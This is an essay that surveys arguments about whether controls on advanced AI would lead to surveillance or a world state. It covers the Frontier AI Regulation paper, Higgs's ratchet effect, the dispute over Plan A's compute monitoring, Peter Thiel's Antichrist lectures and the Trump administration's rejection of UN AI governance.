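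*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and others, 24 contributors in all from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposes safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification through fines to licences. The paper would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities and suggests that requiring them for the models of 2023 might be excessive. It deals mostly with the United States and mentions an international regime only as something allies might build over time.

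The paper does not support Chau's title. It contains no plan to watch citizens and no world authority, and Anderljung and colleagues list the abuse of government power among the dangers of their own scheme. They ask what minimum powers a regulator would need and what checks it should face. They also warn of "regulatory creep", in which officials keep widening the definition of a dangerous capability. Chau grants that a plan aimed at AI and hardware companies "doesn't include normal users". His title seems to rest more on people he has met. He mentions a conversation at an effective altruism conference in London, and a reply he has heard in person that everyone will die without totalitarianism.

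Chau's arguments are better than his title. The paper names three problems: models develop unpredicted capabilities, developers struggle to make released models safe, and models spread quickly. Chau reads these as hostile descriptions of freedom, in which people innovate, build on each other's work and share it. The paper's own examples show how hard it is to stop the sharing. In February 2023, Meta gave access to its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, though later work found that such imitations fall short of the original. Copying a finished model costs very little, but building a better one remains expensive.

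Chau also says the scheme would suit OpenAI and DeepMind, and employees of both are among the contributors. Anderljung and colleagues admit that regulation can strengthen leading companies and that licences could centralise power in the firms that hold them. They suggest supporting smaller developers and making officials wait before working for companies they regulated. It is fair to doubt that these safeguards would be enough.

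Chau's most serious worry is that the state would use companies to police individuals, as he thinks it has done with social media. The paper's proposals could allow this. If testers find that a model poses severe risks but also has safe uses, its developer might have to verify customers' identities and monitor how they use it. Anderljung and colleagues also admit that their approach assumes advanced models will stay expensive. If millions of people could build one, they write, governments might have to put more effort into regulating how people use the models. Chau could have quoted that passage to support his second step, though it describes a possible future, not a current recommendation.

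### "No one is proposing a global surveillance state"

Chau claimed that nobody disagreed, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and believes that superintelligence could kill everyone, rejected the premise. In a weekly round-up in the summer of 2023, he wrote that no one was actually proposing a global surveillance state. Because so few companies make advanced chips, he argued, governments could track them with the technology that already locates smartphones, and could design the system to reveal nothing until somebody gathered too many chips in one place. Officials who needed to shut down a cluster could get a warrant. He thought existing privacy violations were far worse.

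A commenter answered by quoting a tweet in which someone who works on AI policy wrote that there was no plausible solution for a world with artificial general intelligence that "doesn't involve global surveillance or globally centralized power". The commenter wrote that readers could be forgiven for thinking this person had something like a global surveillance state in mind.

The tweet isn't a proposal, and it presents surveillance and centralised power as alternatives. Still, it shows that at least one specialist believed something very close to the accelerationists' second and third steps. Another person in technical AI safety told a colleague that they could not imagine countries coordinating to stop AI without a world government and mass surveillance, and took this as a reason to think nobody could stop it. The colleague disagreed and listed ways groups might govern themselves without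 either. Chau's "no one" is therefore wrong, and the idea does not exist only in critics' minds.

The commenter also had technical objections. Mowshowitz had relied on a paper by the researcher Yonadav Shavit about detecting large training runs without exposing other activity. Shavit himself had called it a high-level design with open problems, and wrote that its guarantees might have to shrink if those problems proved unsolvable. Developers were also learning to train models over the internet on scattered computers, which would defeat a system that watches only data centres, and the commenter expected surveillance to become more invasive in response. Even if a private method existed, governments might build something else, and people would have to live with it.

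Mowshowitz had already conceded part of this in the same article. He wrote that decades from now, dangerous systems might need so little computing power that governments would have to choose between restricting ordinary hardware and letting anyone in the world train an AGI. He hoped researchers would have solved the alignment problem by then. So the two differed mostly over how soon governments would face this choice and what they would do then.

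### The ratchet

The claim that an authority would keep its powers has a respectable academic source in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs's study of how the American federal government grew from the late nineteenth century. He argued that the government takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up some of them afterward, but never returns to where it would otherwise have been. The next emergency then starts from a higher level, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

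Higgs was less interested in the size of the budget than in the range of decisions that officials could make for other people. He argued that this range doesn't shrink back because agencies want to survive, the people who benefit from them lobby to keep them, and courts leave precedents behind. Above all, the public comes to think of the new arrangement as normal. Congress introduced the modern system of withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the war, and employers still withhold it. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a 1917 law about trade with wartime enemies when he closed the banks in 1933.

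Higgs also described an exception to the pattern. The depression of the 1890s was severe, but the federal government hardly grew, which he attributed to the beliefs of the politicians and judges of the day. So whether government grows after a crisis depends partly on what people think it is for. American wartime rationing and most price controls ended soon after 1945, so the stronger claim that no emergency power ever ends is false.

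Both sides use Covid as evidence. Digital Spirits cites Los Angeles, where officials in 2020 authorised cutting off water and electricity to homes and businesses that broke lockdown rules, and Canada, where the government had protesters' bank accounts frozen without a court order. Canada's emergency declaration of February 2022 lasted nine days, and two years later a federal court ruled that it was unreasonable. People who trust institutions will say the checks worked, while libertarians will say that banks now know how to freeze accounts without a court order.

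Supporters of the international controls in the previous section should worry that these could last longer than most of the crises Higgs studied. MIRI's halt might last for decades, and Plan A's slowdown runs to 2040. Agencies would have a long time to acquire staff, allies in Congress and licensed companies that prefer not to face new competitors. The 30-day limit on emergency changes in MIRI's draft is a sensible guard against the ratchet, but it covers only one of the agreement's powers.

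A related objection comes from a writer who likes many of the safety community's aims. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay that followed a discussion with Sam Altman, compares central control of AI to violent revolution, which often ends in an authoritarian regime whatever the revolutionaries wanted. The writer wants developers to build a wide distribution of power into AI from the start, and fears that "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means".

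Higgs's theory also counts against doing nothing. If crises make governments grow, an AI disaster would too, and officials would write the new rules in a panic. Mowshowitz makes this argument in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, July 2026). If people refuse to prepare good tools for fear of abuse, he writes, governments will grab whatever is at hand in an emergency, with worse results. He adds that planning in January 2020 for lockdowns would have seemed crazy and authoritarian but would have been extremely valuable. A libertarian who thinks there is even a modest chance of an AI disaster therefore has some reason to want narrow rules early, with end dates, though one who thinks the chance is close to zero does not.

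### Critics who take the risk seriously

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a personal blog post, responds to an earlier MIRI paper on how to halt dangerous AI. It calls the paper's plan an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap" and objects to chip tracking and hardware kill switches. It also suggests that a single centralised system would be open to corruption and could collapse as a whole. People who are themselves worried about AI have made similar objections, often in more detail.

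One critic, an expert on AI computing workloads who played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, argues that anyone would recognise some proposed controls on the world's computing power as draconian in any other context. Because the restrictions would be severe and the resource is important, whoever ran them would hold enormous power. The critic thinks democracies are weakening and that politicians might use this power to make their own rule permanent. In the critic's view, the result could be worse than no future at all, because it could include vast suffering.

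The same critic rejects the comparison between chips and uranium, for a better reason than Andreessen's. Uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can make sure it goes only to power stations without knowing what people do with the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so an inspector has to look at what a user is doing to know whether a chip is being used dangerously. The critic spent months looking for a technical method that would catch only the dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that probably none existed.

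The critic grants that chips are scarce and that governments can track them, so pointing to the supply chain does not answer this argument. The argument applies less to rules that concern only the size of a cluster, since an inspector can count chips without reading anything on them. The critic also accepts some export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, and asks that people weigh the drawbacks as the measures become more severe.

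That weighing can be written down. Suppose that *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe and *t* the chance of a lasting tyranny, with the subscript 0 for a world without controls and 1 for a world with them. Let *C* and *T* stand for how bad each outcome would be. Leaving aside economic costs, controls are worth having if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C* > (*t*₁ − *t*₀) × *T*

Suppose controls cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 4 per cent and raise the chance of tyranny from 5 to 15 per cent. If tyranny is half as bad as catastrophe, the controls do more good than harm, by 6 to 5. If the two are equally bad, they do more harm than good, by 10 to 6. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones, but the formula shows where people disagree. Andreessen thinks that *p*₀ is roughly zero. The export-control adviser takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, but thinks that severe controls would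 probably add more risk than they remove and that tyranny could be the worse outcome. Plan A holds that its controls would make tyranny less likely (*t*₁ < *t*₀).

#### The dispute over Plan A

The essayist who faulted Plan A in the previous section for having no decision procedures also praises its aims of helping the public understand how companies train AI and narrowing the gap between the models insiders use and the ones everybody else gets. The essayist's complaint is that the plan has no real procedure for settling disagreements between governments over training methods. It forbids a practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe, which the essayist thinks only describes the balance of power. International agreements usually exist to narrow the range of things countries can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is meant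 to do. Because the plan's only fallback is mutual destruction of compute, the essayist asks whether the plan is to hold a regular Cuban missile crisis.

The essayist's other main objection is surveillance. Plan A would let governments read AI systems' traffic through devices attached to the optical cables in data centres. To protect consumers, it includes "zero data retention", meaning a company keeps no record of what users ask or what the AI answers. According to the essay, the plan would fully guarantee this for computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion with no guarantee. The fully private part would be about a millionth of the total. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid surveillance by running a strong model on their own machines.

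This is more serious because Plan A itself expects nearly all work, business and politics to pass through AI. The essayist compares it to giving the government physical access to every file on everyone's computer. The privacy rule is also easy to remove, because the plan has an elaborate mechanism to stop either country from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop either from dropping the rule. The essayist therefore calls the protection a hope rather than a plan.

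One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to give the agreement and would gladly accept a better design. On surveillance, the author argued that every alternative in which AI development continues would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would see less of how it was trained and regulated. Only a complete shutdown, the author said, could claim to be less frightening. The author conceded that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with a much larger private share, and thought that this version would still be better than the other proposals so far. When somebody objected that terrorists would engineer pandemics without the ban, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst.

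This is a large concession, because if the open-weight ban and the tiny private share can go, two of the clauses that most alarm libertarians were never essential. It also leaves the essayist's point about incentives unanswered. Another commenter made that point more general, arguing that every plan to control AI without concentrating power has an otherwise identical version in which the people in charge also take the power, and that they would always prefer that version. The author answered that there are degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one global dictator. Both agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default. The commenter concluded that only a full shutdown avoids this, a conclusion that accelerationists could not welcome.

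Other commenters asked what would change, since the American government can in theory already obtain people's conversations with AI systems in the cloud. Someone replied that officials now have to demand records from a company and give a reason, whereas taps in the hardware would let them look without asking anybody. The essayist compared private AI to strong encryption, arguing that few people need either, but that if enough people use it, using it is not suspicious and everyone can switch to it later. Scott Alexander defended the chip rules themselves in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

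### How likely the disease is

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggested that people's reactions to such plans depend less on how powerful they expect AI to become than on whether they fear AI systems, companies or governments. He also objected that Plan A settles too much in advance and leaves little room for the "uncomfortable" trial and error that real life requires. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* said that he had seriously misrepresented the plan. A reader suggested in the comments that some of these misrepresentations were ordinary disagreements, for instance over whether the government's new powers would be large compared with those it already has. The reply was that the central disagreement is whether AGI and superintelligence are real, and that nearly everything else follows from it.

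Mowshowitz likewise says that the people who call any control of computing power an authoritarian dystopia are mostly the same people who don't expect superintelligence soon. He thinks people who don't expect it should oppose Plan A and say so. The correlation doesn't show which belief came first, but he suspects that some people choose a forecast that lets them go on worrying only about governments. Accelerationists could equally suspect that people who already liked regulation chose a forecast that justifies it.

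Ramez Naam, whose criticism Mowshowitz singled out as one of the better ones, lists the plan's restrictions in detail. He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He grants that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" and says the twentieth century offers many examples of such good intentions. He does support third-party safety audits, and says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid progress, loss of control and AI systems plausibly disposed to do harm. Mowshowitz doubts any evidence would satisfy Naam, and objects to the comparison with fascism and communism, since free countries already have income tax reporting, drug laws and medical licensing without becoming dictatorships. This is a good answer to the charge of authoritarianism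 but a weak one to the ratchet argument, whose supporters would cite the same laws as evidence.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok would not give new institutions much power without "an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions at hand". He asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos, a powerful 2026 Anthropic model, safer. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, answered that the plan does not call for an immediate pause. Mowshowitz added that slowdowns had just happened in response to Mythos.

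Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has long cared about decentralised power, doesn't know which side is right about AI. He would join Plan A's detractors if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030. He credits Plan A with concentrating power less than earlier ideas. He thinks a mechanism that lets any of a few governments halt everyone's computing, including its own, is much safer than one that lets them cut off only the people they dislike.

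Because he is unsure, he suggests that both sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as a very severe pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent, and consider a slowdown if enough of them appear by a certain date. Both sides could sign, since the detractors expect nothing to happen and the worriers expect the opposite. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory, but asks who would make such a deal and why anyone would expect the parties to honour it, since AI developers have already crossed several lines that people used to consider obvious red lines.

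## Peter Thiel's case: fear of catastrophe produces a world state

The investor Peter Thiel expects people who have just lived through a catastrophe to accept almost any authority that promises to keep them safe, and he thinks that authority would end up ruling the world. Buterin's list of warning signs, by contrast, depends on people still choosing a measured response. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and spent $15 million supporting J.D. Vance's Senate campaign in 2022. He usually makes the argument in religious terms, warning of the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who governs the whole earth shortly before the end of the world.

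Thiel set out his view in an interview recorded in October 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and again in June 2025 with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. In September 2025 he began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco, and recordings soon reached journalists. He has also written two essays with a friend, Sam Wolfe, for the conservative religious journal First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World* in late 2025 and *The Pope and the Antichrist* in July 2026. Between the two essays, he gave the lectures again in Rome, near the Vatican. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities at first associated with the Rome event later denied any official involvement.

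### From fear to a world state

An atheist could accept the political half of Thiel's argument. He says people could not imagine a weapon that might end civilisation until nuclear weapons appeared in 1945, and that fears about pandemics, climate change and AI followed. These dangers all cross borders, so frightened people conclude that no single country can protect them. Thiel told Douthat that one-world governance is the "default political solution" to all such risks. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, his fellow Palantir co-founder Lonsdale treats that line as the key to the lectures.

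An authority that wanted to prevent these disasters would have to stop people from developing dangerous technology. For AI, Thiel told the Hoover Institution, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". Andreessen and Chau had already made much the same claim about enforcement. Thiel adds that nobody wants a surveillance state for its own sake, but people who are scared enough will ask for one.

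Thiel came to this idea through fiction. In 1900 the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov wrote a story about an Antichrist who wins power over the world, and the English priest Robert Hugh Benson published a similar novel a few years later. Thiel admires both but complains that neither explains how the Antichrist does it, apart from giving hypnotic speeches. He thinks the explanation is fear of annihilation. One of his examples is *One World or None*, a 1946 film whose narrator tells viewers that the UN must control atomic energy and that the choice is life or death. Thiel and Wolfe find the same idea in Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, where a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York and frightens the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. They also cite the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who doubted that humanity could unite politically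 because it has no enemy on this planet, a role the invented aliens fill in the comic.

Thiel fears that nobody could check a world state's power, because no country would be left outside it. Nobody could leave, either, and he suspects that taxes would be very high, as in an "East Germany with no escape". The Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule has defended very large governments, provided they leave each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel replies that the highest level would always decide matters such as nuclear weapons, not the city of Palo Alto. He also fears a state that merges religious and political authority, and he told his San Francisco audience that Vance, a Catholic convert, was "too close to the Pope".

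His last reason is economic. If governments hold technology back and the economy stops growing, people can gain only at each other's expense, so he expects politics to become nastier and more authoritarian. The world state also might not work. Thiel imagines a global communist government that still loses control of an AI.

The years after 1945 are the best evidence on whether fear of catastrophe produces a world state, and they mostly count against Thiel. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules, but the Soviet Union refused. The world ended up with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine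 nuclear states. Thiel and Wolfe acknowledge that the Cold War put the "one world" project out of sight. Despite the fear of nuclear war, rivalry between the great powers prevented a world state, as rivalry between the United States and China might today. In 2020, most governments responded to the fear of Covid by closing their own borders.

Thiel has better evidence for a weaker claim, that fear can hold back a technology even without a world state. He told Douthat that foreign regulators defer to America's Food and Drug Administration and Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so nobody could design a small reactor and just build it in Argentina. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though cost was also a reason. China has built dozens since the accident, so foreign governments don't always defer.

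### What the theology adds

Thiel's main political use of religion is to argue that biblical language, crazy as it sounds, leaves more room for hope than secular language. Given the choice of "one world or none," he says, people choose one world because nobody wants none. "Antichrist or Armageddon" names two evils, which encourages people to look for a third possibility.

He also takes from it a picture of the tyrant. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist, even as "an effective altruist". His slogan would be "peace and safety", from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel sees nothing wrong with peace and safety in themselves, but thinks the slogan wins far more power now, when the alternative is the end of the world, than it would have in 1750. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*,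 written for evangelical readers, summarizes him as believing that a global elite promising protection from AI and fossil fuels is a bigger danger than either.

The verse only weakly supports this. Paul writes that sudden destruction will overtake people while they are saying "peace and safety", and commentators usually read this as a warning against complacency, not as a tyrant's promise. On that reading, the verse applies to people who dismiss warnings about AI at least as well as to people who give them.

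Thiel also argues that respectable people talk about nuclear war and dangerous AI all the time, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds mad. He concludes that the world state is the danger everyone ignores, so people should worry about it more than about Armageddon. Neglect is a good reason to think about a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Specialists have also neglected this one less than he suggests. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, includes a chapter in which the economist Bryan Caplan warns that a world government would make totalitarianism more likely to last.

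### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thunberg

In his first San Francisco lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* reported these remarks, drawing on recordings that the *Washington Post* had obtained. In the second lecture, Thiel added Bostrom and called the three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science", according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

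All three warn of a catastrophe and want governments to act on it, so they fit the pattern he describes. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) takes "legionnaires" to mean unwitting helpers who create treaties and agencies that a later tyrant could use. If so, their intentions don't matter much. But Thiel's remark was about what they argue for, and anyone can compare it with their writing.

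Bostrom comes closest to the description. The Hoover interviewer read out a line from his paper on the vulnerable world, in which he writes that solving international coordination problems takes "effective global governance". Thiel then attributed to him a world government with extremely effective policing, which would also force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom discusses such a government only as a last resort against a hypothetical invention, and he doesn't endorse it. He is also an odd choice as an enemy of science. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted using technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, an ambition Thiel shares.

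Thiel is right that no country could opt out, because Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of more powerful AI everywhere, by force if necessary. In his 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that he might exempt AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology. He does not ask for a world government. In *The Atlantic* in 2025, as Gizmodo reported, he called for ending the AI race "by international treaty". The draft treaty by his colleagues at MIRI would outlaw some AI research, which is the closest any of these proposals comes to a war on science. Thiel knows the people involved because in 2005 he began funding the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI.

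The description fits Thunberg worst. She has repeatedly told politicians to listen to the scientists. But like the figure Thiel fears, she is suspicious of economic growth. At the UN in 2019 she accused leaders of caring only about money and "fairy tales of eternal economic growth". Thiel believes that societies without growth drift towards tyranny, so he does disagree with her about growth, but her speech did not ask for a world government.

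### Taxes and bank transfers

Thiel says that parts of a world authority already exist, whereas most critics of AI safety only predict one. In his third lecture he listed "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as features of an "Antichrist-like system". He complained that people can hardly hide their money any more, and blamed the US Treasury's bureaucracy, SWIFT (the network banks worldwide use to send each other payment messages) and the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reason's reporter thought the lectures echoed Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, although Thiel never named the book.

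SWIFT's history supports him. In the emergency after the 2001 attacks, the Treasury began secretly obtaining records from the network to trace terrorists' money. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2006, but it continued under an agreement with the European Union and is still running more than twenty years after it began.

The system he describes is mostly American, though. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and under a 2010 law it penalises foreign banks that don't report their American customers. Washington did this alone, using the importance of the dollar, much as it uses export controls on chips. The 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021 is closer to the inescapable taxes he fears. The Trump administration later won American firms an exemption from its main rules, which suggests that a powerful state can still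 refuse.

Thiel calls the United States "ground zero" both for the one-world state and for resistance to it. His version is therefore less comforting to American nationalists than the usual accusation against the UN, because the world state he fears could have its capital in Washington.

### The third way

Thiel thinks ending global trade is nearly impossible. He also rejects the belief that trade will solve every problem, and cites Norman Angell, whose 1910 bestseller *The Great Illusion* argued that economic ties had made war between the great powers pointless, four years before they went to war. Thiel would let countries trade and make treaties, but warily. He wants people who don't believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties, because they will read the details and hold out for better terms. He would also keep developing dangerous technologies, because he thinks stopping would be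 more dangerous.

Beyond that, he mostly advises people to think hard. In San Francisco he declined to give a "systematic formula" and told his listeners to make their own choices. Reason's reporter considered this perhaps the most libertarian thing in the lectures. Thiel and Wolfe end their 2025 essay with a Christian who answers "Neither" to the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and prays for new miracles and new technologies.

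This leaves nearly every question about AI open. It gives no guidance to a government deciding what to do about a laboratory that has lost control of a model. Thiel's rule about treaties might even permit a deal between Washington and Beijing, as long as suspicious people negotiated it and either side could leave. His vagueness is easier to understand given what he expects from AI. He told Douthat that it was "more than a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, perhaps comparable to the internet in the late 1990s, and someone who expects that has little need of a plan for superintelligence.

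Thiel does suggest one other answer, a strong state that holds the Antichrist back. Christian writers call this force the *katechon*, or restrainer. Thiel's example is the anti-communist alliance that America led in the Cold War. In the lectures he said approvingly that "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse", and praised the CIA of that time for acting as a rogue agency. Reason's reporter, who likes much of what Thiel says, found this hard to fit into a libertarian worldview. Thiel's answer also relies on the same logic he warns about, because fear of a global tyranny becomes the excuse for powers that people would otherwise refuse. Lonsdale writes that a restrainer such as the United States can itself become the Antichrist, and calls this one of Thiel's deepest points, but he doesn't explain how citizens would notice in time.

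### Palantir

Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist describes "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel". Gizmodo's writer finds the theory predictably self-serving and thinks that a billionaire defence contractor who helps the American state watch its own population looks rather like the traditional Antichrist. Douthat made a similar point to Thiel in the *Times* interview, suggesting that the Antichrist might be glad to use Palantir's tools. Thiel answered that he did not think this was what he was doing.

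Thiel's financial interests conflict with one another, and they don't make his argument wrong. As an investor in AI companies, he gains from light regulation, but as a co-founder of Palantir, he gains when governments buy surveillance software. In 2018 the Internal Revenue Service, part of the Treasury, agreed to pay Palantir up to $99 million for software that helps its investigators search records for signs of tax crime. Thiel, meanwhile, complains that nobody can hide money from the Treasury. Whether or not this is hypocritical, the contract is evidence that surveillance can grow without fear of catastrophe, because the agency bought the software for an ordinary purpose within one country.

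Lonsdale asks readers to take Thiel seriously partly because of Thiel's record in business and politics. One reader replied that an early investment in Facebook does not qualify anyone to predict the apocalypse. Another, who said he had been a career Navy SEAL, described places with no government, where human life had no value, and objected that unelected AI companies were the ones gathering power.

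### Whether anything could prove him wrong

Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere. He objects that the theory ends the discussion, because if people who want to regulate AI serve the Antichrist, nobody can argue in good faith about whether a particular rule is well designed. Thiel's quarrel with the current pope, Leo XIV, gives this objection some support. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Thiel regards Leo's openness to AI regulation as serving the Antichrist's cause, and Baptist News Global's *Tech billionaire Peter Thiel takes on popes, delves into end-times theology* (2026) reports that Thiel accused Leo of being a Chinese communist agent.

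Lichtenberg is less reliable on the July 2026 essay, which he presents as a portrait of a regulator who builds global rules for technology. Thiel and Wolfe write mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng, and they compare Küng's project for a shared world ethic with the Antichrist's promise of peace. They mention AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and the reference to legionnaires comes from the lectures, not the essay.

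The religious version of the theory is very hard to disprove. Thiel writes that nobody else is talking about the Antichrist, and that for most of Christian history people would have seen this as a sign that he was near. The theologian Farrow, in *Corrupting the Katechon*, calls the first claim untrue. Thiel also treats constant talk of Armageddon as a sign, so both silence about the Antichrist and talk of Armageddon confirm the theory. The United States can be either the restrainer or the tyrant, and Thiel gives no date or name for the Antichrist.

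The secular version of Thiel's argument implies that after a serious AI disaster, governments would give an international body powers over research that they could not take back. That forecast would be wrong if each country passed its own laws instead, or if two countries made a deal and one later left it. People might still lose some freedom because of fear, but under their existing governments.

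## The Trump administration's case: national sovereignty and the AI "hoax"

Thiel worries about what frightened people might create in the future, while Donald Trump's officials care more about who makes the rules now. Their main claim is that no foreign body should govern American AI, which could be right even if AI were extremely dangerous. Trump has also claimed that the danger is invented. Other critics of AI safety go further and claim that the people giving the warnings want a world government. Someone can believe any of these claims without believing the rest, so it matters who in the administration has said what.

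### The Action Plan and the Security Council

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, set out the administration's position on international bodies. Its chapter on diplomacy deals mostly with selling American chips, models and standards abroad, and one heading reads "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The plan supports like-minded nations working together to encourage AI. But it complains, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, that too many of these efforts have pushed "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that clash with American values. It also says that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

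The July 2025 plan also advises American diplomats to "leverage" their country's position inside these bodies and argue for the American approach. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* describes this passage as neglected and calls the administration's attitude to such bodies "often inconsistent".

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also rejected global governance of AI. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, written by a supporter, interprets the speech to mean that the UN will never dictate American AI policy.

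The UN's automatic transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), shows what speakers proposed before Kratsios answered. Guterres asked for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", a binding ban on weapons that kill without human control, and a rule that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. Yoshua Bengio wanted agreements that countries could verify, and supported a list of international red lines. Neither proposed a body to run American AI companies. Bengio also warned governments not to surrender national sovereignty to AI companies or their models.

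Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, replied that regulation stays with sovereign states, according to the NBC News story *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. That is true of the UN's existing AI bodies, but a sovereigntist could fairly answer that Guterres was asking for more than the current arrangements.

The United States repeated the message in a statement to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. American diplomats called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". They also predicted that AI would make countries more confident in arms control agreements, so they had no objection to arms control as such.

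### Kratsios in New Delhi

Kratsios gave the fullest explanation of the policy on 20 February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that "risk-focused obsessions" such as climate or equity give officials an excuse for bureaucracy and centralisation and, in the name of safety, make it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyrannical control". The accelerationists reach a similar conclusion, but Kratsios left out most of the reasoning behind it. He did not explain who the tyrant would be or how a UN discussion forum would help one.

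He also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects companies that are already ahead and keeps poorer countries out of the AI economy. "Speculative" is milder than "invented", and even people who fear a superintelligence could accept the word, since nobody can observe one yet, and still want precautions.

His comparison with nuclear power doesn't quite fit his argument, because the history of that industry is, if anything, a case against heavy regulation at home. Like Thiel, he sees nuclear power as a source of abundance that frightened societies abandoned. But national regulators, local opposition and rising costs held back American reactors, not an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a proposal by President Eisenhower, and part of its job is to promote peaceful nuclear energy.

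Kratsios named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". The Dialogue did not hold its first session until July, so he could only have been judging the preparations. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), an AFP report, says Guterres told the same summit that morning that he wanted the UN's new scientific panel to "make human control a technical reality". Whether that sounds frightening probably depends on whether the listener thinks humans might lose control of AI.

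Kratsios told other governments that joining international efforts would be either "purely symbolic" or "a sacrifice of national self-determination". Those are the bottom and top of the ladder of authority described in the first section, and much of what governments do together falls between them.

He wanted every country to have "real AI sovereignty", by which he meant running the best available technology on its own soil and under its own laws. That technology, he said, is American. Washington would help with loans, and volunteers in a "Tech Prosperity Corps", an offshoot of the Peace Corps, would help with installation. He promised that each country would own what was built.

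This is a real offer, and many governments at the UN's Geneva meeting in July wanted the same help. But a country that builds its public services on American chips needs Washington's permission for the next shipment. Kratsios himself complained that the Biden administration's export rules had put India in a second tier. Those rules were issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration withdrew them four months later, so a buyer's sovereignty may depend on who wins American elections. According to The Independent News' *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at UN General Assembly*, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he did not want any country to become "the vassal of one of the great powers". He proposed that countries pool their money to build an open-source model.

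### "Real-world harms"

By June 2026 the State Department had not ruled out some international cooperation on AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyber-attacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, which he called "real-world harms". He said the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

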